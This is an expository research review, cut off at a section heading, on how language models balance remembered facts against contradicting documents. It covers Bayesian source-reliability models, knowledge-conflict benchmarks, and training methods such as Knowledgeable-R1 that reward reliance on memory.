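The calculations so far assume that the source's reliability is known, but an agent usually has to estimate it. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) distinguishes two ways to do this. An agent can compare a source's past claims with what turned out to be true, as doctors can with a pregnancy test. Without such a record, it can check whether the source's claims fit what it already believes. Someone who believes vaccines don't cause autism, and reads that they do, will become a little less sure of that belief and will also consider the source less reliable.

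The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann put this second method into a simple formula. A source is either fully reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or it makes its claims at random. Let h be the probability the agent gives the claim before reading, ρ the probability that the source is reliable, and a the probability that a random source would make the claim anyway. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, work out what one report does. In the notation used here:

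- The odds that the claim is true rise by a factor of 1 + ρ/((1 − ρ)a).
- The agent multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by h/a.

The agent's prior opinion of the claim, h, does not appear in the first factor, so a report gets no extra weight for agreeing with the agent. But h does determine how the report changes the agent's trust in the source. Trust falls if h is lower than the probability that a random source would make the claim.

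In the chief executive example, if the model gives a news site a 63% chance of being reliable and assumes that an unreliable site would announce a new chief 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a report is 18, as before. A model that has lowered its confidence in the old chief to account for elapsed time gives a new chief a 19% chance. This is more than 10%, so the report raises its estimate of the site's reliability. A model that is still 95% confident in the old chief gives a new one only a 5% chance, so the same report lowers that estimate.

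Now suppose the site correctly reports new chiefs at several companies, one after another. For each company, the model had been 95% sure of the old name 18 months earlier, and the changes are independent. The table shows the model's trust in the site and the probability it gives to each reported change.

| True reports read | Aged beliefs: trust in site | Aged beliefs: each new chief | Unaged beliefs: trust in site | Unaged beliefs: each new chief |
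|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 81% | 46% | 49% |
| 2 | 86% | 89% | 30% | 33% |
| 3 | 92% | 93% | 18% | 22% |

To the model with unaged beliefs, accurate news looks improbable, so each report lowers its trust in the site. The next report then carries less weight, and the stale beliefs persist and lower that trust further. Later reports even reverse what the model learned from the first one, and with enough accurate news its confidence in the old names returns almost to 95%. Every step follows Bayes' rule exactly, but the model made a mistake before the first report by failing to age its beliefs.

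*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) describes a similar loop in an economic model. In the model, agents learn how accurate sources are by checking them against their own reasoning. Small biases in that reasoning can cause large differences in which sources the agents trust, and can make them overconfident. Agents can disagree about as much when they see diverse sources as when they see only sources they agree with, so showing a biased reader a wider range of pages may not help.

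Reading a document doesn't change a language model's weights, so this kind of loop could occur only within one context, or across rounds of training if developers used the model's own judgments of sources as training data.

### When distrust turns into belief in the opposite

The philosopher Erik Olsson also allows for sources that are systematically wrong. In *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (Olsson, 2013), an agent assigns probabilities to a source's possible degrees of reliability, from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). If the average is 0.5, the agent learns nothing about the claim from the source. If it is lower, the agent takes each report as evidence for the opposite. Olsson notes that even someone whose own inquiries always give the right result can end up in a vicious circle, becoming more confident in a falsehood and more convinced that those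 inquiries are misleading.

For example, suppose a model puts the chance that there is a new chief at 5% and starts with moderate trust (0.67 on average) in a source that truthfully reports the change four times. Olsson's formulas process the reports one at a time, starting each step from the results of the previous one. The last column shows the result of weighing all four reports together from the original starting point.

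| True reports read | Average trust, one at a time | New chief, one at a time | New chief, all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 8.1% | 17.4% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 4.9% | 20.8% |

When the model processes the reports one at a time, the third and fourth true reports lower the probability it assigns to the truth. Ageing the belief first only partly fixes this. The probability of a new chief then starts at 19%, rises to 43% after four reports and begins to fall with the fifth.

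Merdes and colleagues explain that after the first report, the agent's opinions of the claim and the source are linked, because if the claim is true, the source is probably good. Updating one report at a time ignores that link, and the result can depend on the order in which the reports arrive. Weighing all the reports together avoids the error, but the agent has to remember every report and redo the calculation for each new one, which Merdes and colleagues consider unrealistic for people. A language model that has all the documents in its context at once is better placed to weigh them together, though it may not do so.

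### What the simulations found

In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) simulated how much harm misjudging evidence does. Each agent received ten reports from one source about a single claim. The researchers varied how accurate the source was and how often such claims were true, and ran each combination 1,000 times. Some agents adjusted their trust after every report, and others kept it at 0.66. Merdes and colleagues later extended the simulations to Bovens and Hartmann's formula.

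When the agents began with no opinion about the claim, adjusting trust made almost no difference to the accuracy of their final beliefs. None of them coped with a source that was consistently wrong, because an agent that starts out mildly trusting mistakes the source's consistent lies for the truth.

The researchers then told the agents how often claims of this kind were true. Olsson's agent now estimated its source's reliability better, but its beliefs improved only modestly. When nearly all such claims were true, or nearly all were false, both kinds of trust-adjusting agent ignored the reports almost entirely. In those cases, Olsson's agent did worse than the fixed-trust agent if the source was highly reliable. A language model that is confident in its stored knowledge and reads a reliable news site is in much the same position.

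Adjusting trust has larger benefits and larger harms when agents talk to one another. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) simulated networks of 50 agents over 50 rounds, 100 times at each level of source accuracy. The claim the agents were judging was always true. When sources were right more than half the time, communicating agents that adjusted their trust approached the truth faster at first. Agents with fixed trust later caught up, and visibly overtook the others when source accuracy was 0.66. The group's average belief settled away from the truth in more runs with adjustable trust than with fixed trust, and some groups with adjustable trust split into lasting opposed camps.

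An isolated agent with fixed trust learned slowly. But von Sydow and colleagues point out that it will eventually reach the truth if its source is right more often than not, because its beliefs don't affect how much weight it gives the next report. They conclude that it should in time overtake all the other agents, although they did not run the simulation long enough to see this.

### Is such distrust rational?

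An improbable message is often a good reason to suspect its source. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives the example of a text message asking for money, which may cause concern if it comes from a family member but suggests a scam if it comes from an acquaintance. Suppose both people are ten times as likely to ask when they need money as when they don't, but the acquaintance hardly ever asks. The likelihood ratios are equal, so a reader who was certain of the sender's identity would draw the same conclusion about need from both messages. A reader who allows for scammers, who always ask, should be more suspicious of the acquaintance's message. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which people reasoned this way, lowering their opinion of a source after it made an unexpected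 claim.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that two people can correctly apply Bayes' rule to the same data and move further apart, so growing disagreement doesn't prove that anyone has reasoned badly. Henderson and Gebharter found that differences in trust are enough to cause this. In their model, a single report always moves both readers' opinions of a claim in the same direction, but conflicting reports can move them in opposite directions. For example, Alice thinks a defendant is 75% likely to be guilty, and Bob thinks 25%. Alice trusts the first of two witnesses more, and Bob trusts the second more. When the first witness supports guilt and the second denies it, Alice's estimate rises to 87% and Bob's falls to 20%.

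Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, makes a broader defense. He cites simulations by Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel in which all 285 types of group they tried became divided to some degree. Preventing agents from adjusting their trust slowed the division but did not stop it. Olsson attributes the division to agents interpreting messages in light of their expectations while allowing that a source may be systematically wrong, and he considers neither irrational.

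In his simplest example, Mary thinks a claim is 75% likely to be true and John thinks it is 25% likely. Both expect a source to be right half the time, but allow that it could be somewhat more or less reliable. The source keeps repeating that the claim is true. The first message doesn't change their beliefs about the claim, but it raises Mary's trust in the source and lowers John's. From the second message on, their beliefs diverge, and after 20 rounds Mary is almost certain the claim is true and John is almost certain it is false.

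This example is weaker than it looks because it depends on John and Mary taking the messages one at a time. Their trust is spread evenly around one half, so a long run of identical messages is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. If they weighed the whole run together, neither would change their mind about the claim. Henderson and Gebharter's result and the loop with the news site don't have this flaw.

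Standard Bayesian theory also limits what such defenses can excuse. According to *Rational Polarization*, the theory requires an agent's present opinion to match its estimate of its future rational opinion, so the agent cannot foresee which way its reading will move it. (The article defends predictable polarization, but only by rejecting the standard assumptions.) The model with unaged beliefs meets this requirement, since it assigns a low probability to reading several reports of new chiefs. A model would violate the requirement if it could predict that any set of search results would make it surer of its stored answer.

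The defense therefore covers how an agent reasons from its starting trust, but does little to show whether that trust was right. Resistance training could set a model's starting trust too low, and flawless reasoning would then not protect it from the loop. To correct this, the model would need evidence about a source's reliability that doesn't depend on the disputed belief, such as how accurately the site reported appointments before the cutoff. Such a record helps only if the model knows what actually happened, and von Sydow and colleagues doubt that anyone can be completely certain of that. Hahn and colleagues also found conditions in which no strategy for judging evidence leads to accurate beliefs.

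## How models weigh their memory against a contradicting document

Researchers measure how much a model trusts its sources by asking it a question without a document, then asking again with a passage that supports a different answer. They count how often the model keeps its first answer and how often it switches to the passage's. In most of these experiments, the passage is a counterfactual document, a text altered to state something false, usually by swapping one name for another.

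The usual score is the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + answers taken from the document)

A ratio of 20% means that the model kept its original answer in one of every five cases where it gave either that answer or the document's. The ratio excludes all other answers, which some models give often.

### Swapped names

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced the ratio in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They fine-tuned T5, a family of models small by today's standards, to answer questions from a passage. In a passage about the First World War, they replaced Germany with Taiwan, so that the United States appeared to declare war on Taiwan in April 1917. When they asked whom the US had fought, the model still answered Germany. A version fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, gave the original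 answer up to 20% of the time. A version fine-tuned on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time.

These models held on mainly to answers they had seen in fine-tuning. In one comparison, the ratio was 27% on test questions whose answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data and 1.5% on the rest. The 1.5% is weak evidence that the model gives up what it remembers when a document contradicts it, because Longpre and colleagues counted every question the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, which it could do by reading alone. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) note in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* that a very low ratio may mean the model never knew the original answer.

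Larger models relied more on memory. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Models also learned to fall back on memory if the passages used in fine-tuning often lacked the answer. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) gave their models several passages per question during training, and the ratio stayed below 3.6% on Natural Questions.

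In 2021, Longpre and colleagues wanted a model that followed the passage, so they treated the answer "Germany" as an error. To correct it, they added altered passages to the fine-tuning data, with the false name as the right answer. The ratio on familiar questions fell from 27% to 2%, and accuracy on unfamiliar, unaltered questions rose by seven percentage points. A fairly small change in training data therefore made the model defer to documents almost completely.

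### Persuasive passages and divided evidence

Swapping one name for another in a passage can leave details that contradict the new name. If a passage calls London the capital of the USA but also mentions the Washington Monument, a model has good reason to doubt it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, therefore had ChatGPT write new passages from scratch. One claimed that Néma, a town in Mauritania, was the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cited a government website and a royal palace as evidence. To make sure they were testing firm beliefs, the researchers dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading a passage that supported its original answer.

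The eight models the team tested often kept their original answers when shown the swapped names, but readily changed them when shown the coherent passages. The team then mixed passages that supported a model's answer with passages that contradicted it. The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works.

| Passages for and against the model's answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
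|---|---|---|---|
| None for, 2 against | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |
| 2 for, none against | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and GPT-4 did keep its answer half the time when passages against it outnumbered those for it two to one. But the 65% figure, which comes from evenly divided evidence, is not by itself a sign of bias. Two equally good passages on opposite sides cancel out, so by Bayes' rule a perfect reasoner would keep its original answer every time.

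The order of the passages can also affect whether a model keeps its answer, which is harder to justify because the evidence is the same. Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% of the time when it came second. Order had little effect on GPT-4.

The ratio doesn't measure accuracy either. Xie and colleagues kept questions that the models had answered wrongly. GPT-4 had answered nearly half of PopQA wrongly without documents, so some of the answers it repeated despite a contradicting document were wrong.

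### Counting both errors

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) separated cases where the model's memory was right from cases where the document was right. They wrote 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, and paired each with a real passage containing the answer. They also made altered copies of the passages, some with small errors and some with absurd ones. The first column of figures in the table shows how often a model adopted the document's false answer when its own had been right. The second shows how often it kept its own wrong answer when the document was right.

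| Model | Adopted a false answer | Refused a true one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

All six models, which date from 2024 or earlier, accepted false documents far more often than they rejected true ones. Claude Opus accepted about half as many false documents as GPT-4o and rejected true ones about as often. It was therefore better at telling them apart, as measured by d′ from signal detection theory, which is about 1.8 for Claude Opus and 1.0 for GPT-4o.

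Part of this discernment came from rejecting implausible values. The correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It switched to 30 when shown the true document and to 45 when shown an altered one, but kept its own answer when the document listed 3, 12 or 300. The models were also less likely to follow the document when they assigned a higher probability to their own answer. A ten-point rise in that probability reduced the likelihood by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

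Wu and colleagues tried to use this to improve accuracy. They had the model answer with and without the document, then kept the answer in which it was more confident relative to its usual confidence in that condition. With the two kinds of conflict weighted equally, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It adopted a false claim from the document in 10.7% of all cases, down from 30.4%, but rejected a true one in 8.5%, up from 2.1%.

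Whether that is an improvement depends on how often contradicting documents are right. If the two errors do equal harm, then by these figures the method reduces total harm as long as fewer than about three-quarters of such documents are right. In the earlier example of the chief executives, the share of contradicting reports from good sources that were right passed three-quarters about a year after the training cutoff.

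Giving models more documents helped them resist false answers with a smaller loss of true ones. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o five passages instead of one, it adopted 38% of the false answers instead of 58%, and rejected true ones about as often as before. Claude Opus improved less, and more often gave an answer that matched neither its memory nor the document.

### Corrections from real documents

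Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) ran a test closer to ordinary use, with unaltered passages, in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They took six existing question sets, kept the questions a model answered wrongly from memory, and showed the model a passage with the right answer. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B kept their old answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the question set. Llama 2 and Mixtral answered correctly about 77% of the time on average. Most of their remaining errors were new wrong answers, which suggests that the problem was poor reading of the passage more than reliance on memory.

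Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models' tendency to ignore retrieved documents is not a significant practical problem. This conclusion holds better for mistaken beliefs than for outdated ones. Many of the wrong answers were probably little more than guesses, and ClashEval showed that models give up uncertain answers easily. But an outdated belief may have appeared thousands of times in the training text, so a model can hold it as firmly as any correct one.

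The few failures were more likely when the model's wrong answer appeared somewhere in the passage. Asked who the main performer was at a Super Bowl halftime show, a model stuck with Beyoncé even though the passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. Across the question sets, such a mention made Llama 2 7B 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep its old answer. Even adding the old answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text", raised the rate by a similar amount. This matters for news because true updates will often contain the outdated answer that the model has stored. A report on a new chief executive, for example, usually names the previous one.

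### Instructions and earlier answers

More recent work has found that the same model can appear to rely too much on its memory or too much on the document, depending on its instructions. As described earlier, plausible passages often swayed GPT-5.2 even when it was told to rely on its own knowledge. When Sun and colleagues instead told it to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with passages that implausibly contradicted its beliefs than with passages that agreed with them. Conflict made little difference when the task was only to copy out the sentence containing the answer.

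The same interference appeared when a model graded other models' answers. GPT-4o marked an answer wrong for giving dangerous advice on toothache, although the answer matched the passage and the official solution. In a check of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less often than the humans agreed with one another. If developers used such a grader in training, it could penalize a model for accepting a true update that the grader had not learned.

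In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (May 2026), independent researcher Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier results conflict because the experiments tested three different situations. In this account, when a model is given only a contradicting document, the document's quality matters most. When the model is also given its own answer, the outcome depends on how well it learned the fact. An explicit instruction about which source to use can override both factors.

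Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 PopQA questions. Each document was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The last column comes from a subset of 100 questions.

| Model | Document alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
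| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Four of the five models repeated an unsourced falsehood almost every time. They may not have believed it, since a user who supplies a sentence and then asks about it may want the answer it contains. The last column supports this interpretation for the first three models, which gave the false answer far less often when the instruction changed.

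When a model's answer appeared as its own earlier turn in the conversation, the model held on more firmly to well-known facts. GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer on 94.6% of the questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and on 71.0% of those about the most-viewed. (The paper's discussion mistakenly gives the 94.6% figure for well-known facts.) Having the user report that GPT-5.5 had given the answer was not enough, as the model still switched 98.2% of the time.

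The framework explains these results better than the older ones. Longpre's models tended to stick with their memory, while Xie's tended to accept the contradicting document. Jeripity Venkata attributes this gap to the coherence of the passages, but did not vary coherence in the new experiment. Xie and colleagues did vary coherence, on the same models, and found that it made a large difference. Longpre's models were also much smaller and fine-tuned on similar questions, so coherence may not account for the whole gap.

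Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind...*, found that the same models were both too stubborn and too easily swayed. When a model could see its earlier answer, it kept that answer too often, yet it also gave too much weight to criticism of it. A single score for stubbornness can hide both faults. A developer who noticed only the second, and trained the model to hold its ground, might make the first worse.

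The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of model. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 openly available models of up to 32 billion parameters with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models again tended to rely more on memory, partly because the smallest had few facts to recall. Several could not name the author of any book in the test. But rephrasing the question could change the share of answers a model took from memory by 80 percentage points or more.

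Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, had inconsistent effects. On the questions about capitals, it made the instruction-following versions of Mistral's Ministral 3 give the memorized answer 41 points more often, but made the reasoning versions give it 14 points less often. The comparison doesn't isolate which part of post-training caused these changes.

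### Facts that change and facts that don't

A model that accounts for its beliefs going out of date, as in the earlier example, should change its answer more readily when a document contradicts it about who runs a company than about the year the company was founded.

Augenstein's group found instead that contradicting text moved models more on facts that never change. Their question set, DynamicQA, has three kinds of fact: static facts, which have one answer; temporal facts, which change over time; and disputable facts, which depend on point of view. They gave models altered passages and measured persuasion by how far each passage shifted the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. A fact's changeability predicted resistance more consistently than its subject's popularity did.

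The models were least likely to accept a contradiction about facts that change over time, where it is most likely to be an update, and most likely to accept one about fixed facts, where it is most likely to be false. A model reading news needs to do the opposite. The researchers had expected models to be easier to persuade about changeable facts, because their training text would contain several answers and leave them uncertain.

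A low persuasion score doesn't prove that a model kept its old answer, because a model that already gives some probability to several possible chief executives needs a smaller shift to adopt a new one. The passages were also altered, so the experiment didn't test whether models accept true updates.

Jeripity Venkata found that a subject's popularity predicted whether a model resisted contradiction, but how often editors had revised the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, did not. Most of those questions, however, were about directors, authors and genres, which don't change. Editors may revise a film's entry often even when the facts stay the same, so the result hardly applies to questions such as who holds an office now.

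Models have trouble with dates even when memory isn't the main issue. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on documents that disagreed with one another because they described different times. The best model, GPT-5, got 68.0% correct.

### The limits of altered documents

Longpre and colleagues scored "Germany" as a failure because they wanted the model to follow the passage, but ClashEval would score the same answer to the same passage as a success because it is true.

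Falsehoods and updates can also look the same to a model. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example "Spain defeated Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final". In 2025 a researcher could have used this sentence as a counterfactual document, and would have praised a model for continuing to name Argentina as world champions. After the 2026 final, the sentence became a true correction. A model trained before the final and given only this sentence as its prompt cannot tell which test it is in. The answers "Spain" and "Argentina" earn different scores only because the experimenter knows the result.

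Wu and colleagues point out that a model could score well on a test made up only of planted falsehoods by always ignoring the document. They included true documents in ClashEval, which exposes that strategy. But their altered documents included doses ten times too high, which a model can reject as implausible without knowing anything about the source. Plausibility doesn't help a model judge a document that names a new chief executive, because the new name is as plausible as the old one. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Kortukov and colleagues tried to separate outdated beliefs from mistaken ones, which requires facts that really changed after a model's cutoff.

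Some evidence suggests that models treat a late date as a sign that a claim is false. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote false passages and asked models whether each was misinformation. Some passages gave the false claim dates in the future. On simple facts it knew, GPT-4o identified 91.4% of the ordinary false passages and 99.3% of the future-dated ones. Qwen2.5 14B, a smaller open model, identified 68.9% and 99.3%.

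In 2024, it was reasonable to be suspicious of a claim about 2027 stated as established fact. But a model that assumes today's date is its training cutoff would be just as suspicious of a true report from the year after its cutoff. The scores count only false passages, so they don't show whether models would reject such a report.

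## Training a model to prefer its memory to a document

Longpre and colleagues used altered passages to train a model to follow documents. A developer can use the same kind of passage to teach the opposite, by marking the true answer as right and rewarding the model for falling back on its memory. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents a method for this called Knowledgeable-R1. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) The team wanted a model that ignores false documents but still learns from true ones, and measured both, so the results show part of what a model loses when it learns to resist documents.

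### How Knowledgeable-R1 rewards memory

Knowledgeable-R1 builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes a group of answers to each question and a program scores them against one another. If R is an answer's reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then:

advantage = (R − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This often happens when the document is false, because a model that nearly always follows the document will give the false answer every time, leaving no right answer to reinforce.

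Knowledgeable-R1 solves this by supplying answers from memory. For each question:

1. The model writes 16 answers without seeing the document.
2. It writes 16 more with the document in the prompt.
3. The program takes the answers from step 1 and calculates how likely the model would be to give them after reading the document. Training can then raise or lower that likelihood, even for answers the model would almost never give with the document in front of it.

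The method uses two kinds of advantage. The local advantage compares each answer only with others written under the same conditions, so it compares document-based answers only with other document-based answers. The global advantage pools the document-based answers from step 2 with the memory-based answers from step 3 and compares each answer with the pool's average.

| Answers | Advantage used in training |
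|---|---|
| Written without the document | Local |
| Written with the document | Local + global |
| From memory, re-scored with the document in the prompt | Global, multiplied by β if negative |

Suppose the model always remembers the right answer and a false document always misleads it. The memory-based answers score 1 and the document-based answers 0, so their global advantages are +1 and −1. If the memory is wrong and the document right, the signs are reversed. The factor β, which ranges from 0.01 to 1, reduces the penalty for relying on memory. When β is 0.01, a wrong answer from memory has an advantage of −0.01, while a right one still has +1. Document-based answers always keep their full advantage, so training still rewards the model for using true documents.

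The program recalculates β for each batch of questions:

β = (D − G) / (−L), kept between 0.01 and 1

Here D is the total advantage of the document-based answers, G is the sum of the memory-based answers' positive advantages, and L is the absolute value of the sum of their negative advantages. The advantages in a pool add up to zero, so if each batch contains whole pools, D equals L − G and the formula simplifies to β = 2G/L − 1. The factor therefore falls to its minimum when G is about half of L or less. This means the penalty for relying on memory is smallest when memory-based answers perform badly.

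In one training run, β fell from 0.23 to 0.01 within eight steps. Knowledgeable-R1 interprets this as a sign that training had quickly identified the documents as unreliable. But by the paper's own formula, the drop shows that document-based answers received higher rewards than memory-based ones.

### What the model gained and lost

The team trained several open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, on questions from ConFiQA. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built ConFiQA in *Context-DPO* by taking facts from Wikidata, having GPT-4 write passages around them, and swapping in false names. Its QA questions ask for a single fact. Its MC questions require a chain of two to four facts, and their false passages change every fact in the chain. Half the training documents were true and half were false.

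The table shows the percentage of correct answers Qwen2.5-7B gave, depending on whether the untrained model's memory and the document were right. "Ordinary" means GRPO with the document always in the prompt. (The paper labels the MC columns "MR", the name of another question set, but the figures match its MC results elsewhere.)

| Memory | Document | MC, ordinary | MC, Knowledgeable-R1 | QA, ordinary | QA, Knowledgeable-R1 |
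|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 93.2 | 95.2 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 46.5 | 79.6 | 62.5 | 66.0 |
| Wrong | Right | 72.2 | 69.1 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.4 | 22.6 | 8.6 | 11.9 |

On the MC questions, Knowledgeable-R1 gained 33 percentage points where the document was wrong and lost three where the document should have corrected the model. On the QA questions it gained slightly in both cases. If the two errors do equal harm, Knowledgeable-R1 comes out ahead on the MC questions as long as no more than about 91% of contradicting documents are right. In the earlier example of the chief executives, the share of contradicting reports from careful sources that are right doesn't pass that level until nearly four years after the training cutoff. This comparison assumes that the model does as well on real news as on ConFiQA.

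Much of the resistance comes from softening the penalty. When the team held β fixed, accuracy on the MC questions fell from 79.6% to 52.2% where memory was right, but rose from 69.1% to 72.7% where the document was right. On the QA questions, accuracy fell 12.5 points where memory was right and rose 1.5 points where the document was right.

The team was aware that a model could resist documents too much. It uses "overcorrection" for cases where a reliable document differs slightly from memory, for example because a country has a new capital, and says the model should then trust the document because it is more recent. The team therefore gave document-based answers a local advantage as well as a global one. Without the local advantage, accuracy in cases where the document should correct the model dropped by about two points on MC and four on QA. But the local advantage only compares document-based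 answers with one another, so it teaches the model to read documents better, and nothing in the formulas depends on how recent a document is.

Developers can also adjust how strongly training favors document-based answers. Doubling the weight on these answers raised accuracy on MC questions with true documents from 75.5% to 78.0%, slightly above ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy with false documents fell from 37.3% to 32.7%, still well above the 19.7% from ordinary training. The team kept equal weights as the more cautious choice, which makes sense if false documents are the main danger. A developer whose model reads mostly accurate news might reasonably choose the doubled weight.

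### How the mix of documents matters

The team also varied the share of false documents in training. These are Qwen2.5-7B's scores on the MR questions, which require a chain of facts. The false passages alter only one fact in each chain.

| False documents in training | Correct with true documents | Correct with false documents | Ordinary training, correct with false documents |
|---|---|---|---|
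| 1% | 72.1% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| 25% | 73.8% | 29.3% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 75.1% | 43.9% | 26.9% |

The team argues that the model learned to recognize unreliable documents rather than simply how common they were, because it beat ordinary training even when only 1% of documents were false. That three-point lead is weak support, and resistance more than doubled as the share of false documents rose. Better evidence is that scores with true documents also rose, which would be surprising if the model had only become more suspicious. The team did not try a mix with more false documents than true ones, so its results don't show what happens when resisting is nearly always right.

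*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes agents stubborn, using small models trained from scratch on millions of puzzle games where the right answer was known exactly. In a typical puzzle, a key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, but in 5% of games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The probability that the lock has changed is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. An agent with one attempt left should therefore try the key again after one failure but switch to the hammer after two.

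Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. After it, they chose the hammer 10% and 77% of the time. The training made them more decisive in both directions, even though the key was usually the winning choice.

The result changed when the original games rarely showed a player switching at the right moment. When players switched in at most 1 in 232 such decisions, none of 90 training runs learned to switch, and reinforcement learning made agents even less likely to choose the hammer. They rarely tried it, so they had few chances to be rewarded for it. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. A run had about a 50% chance of learning once the expected number of groups of attempts in which switching won reached 35.

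This explains why Knowledgeable-R1 has to supply memory-based answers, since a model that follows nearly every document will seldom produce them. It also suggests that if a model almost never accepted corrections, further reinforcement learning with few true corrections might make it even more resistant to correction. That is an extrapolation, because the agents in these puzzles learned from their own failed attempts, not from documents, and the largest had only 85 million parameters.

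### Can a model resist falsehoods without losing corrections?

Two methods from 2026 scored better than Knowledgeable-R1 with both true and false documents, at least on Qwen2.5-7B. TRACE, from *Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), has the model debate each training question with two other models, a stronger critic and a judge. It then trains the model toward the right answers and away from wrong ones that came up in the debate. RAPS-DA, from *Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), trains three copies of a model as specialists in reliable, mixed and false documents. A single model then learns from whichever specialist fits the example.

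| Qwen2.5-7B on MR questions | Correct with true documents | Correct with false documents |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 65.7% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 77.6% | 26.9% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1% | 43.9% |
| TRACE | 90.9% | 47.6% |
| RAPS-DA | 89.3% | 51.5% |

So on this benchmark, a model can become more resistant to false documents without accepting fewer corrections from true ones. But part of TRACE's lead comes from training the model to finish its answers, which is unrelated to choosing between memory and document. Models sometimes wrote "First" instead of "First Lady of the United States" and lost the point. Without this training, TRACE scored 83.0% with true documents and 42.6% with false ones, where it no longer beat Knowledgeable-R1. On Llama 3.1 8B, even the full version did worse than Knowledgeable-R1 with false documents on these questions. RAPS-DA beat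 Knowledgeable-R1 with both true and false documents on that model too.

None of the papers on the three methods tests facts that changed after the model's training cutoff. The true documents they use mostly supply answers the model didn't know, and the false ones are mostly passages with swapped names. The papers therefore don't show how the trained models would treat a true report that contradicts something that was true when they were trained.

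### When a true report looks like a false passage

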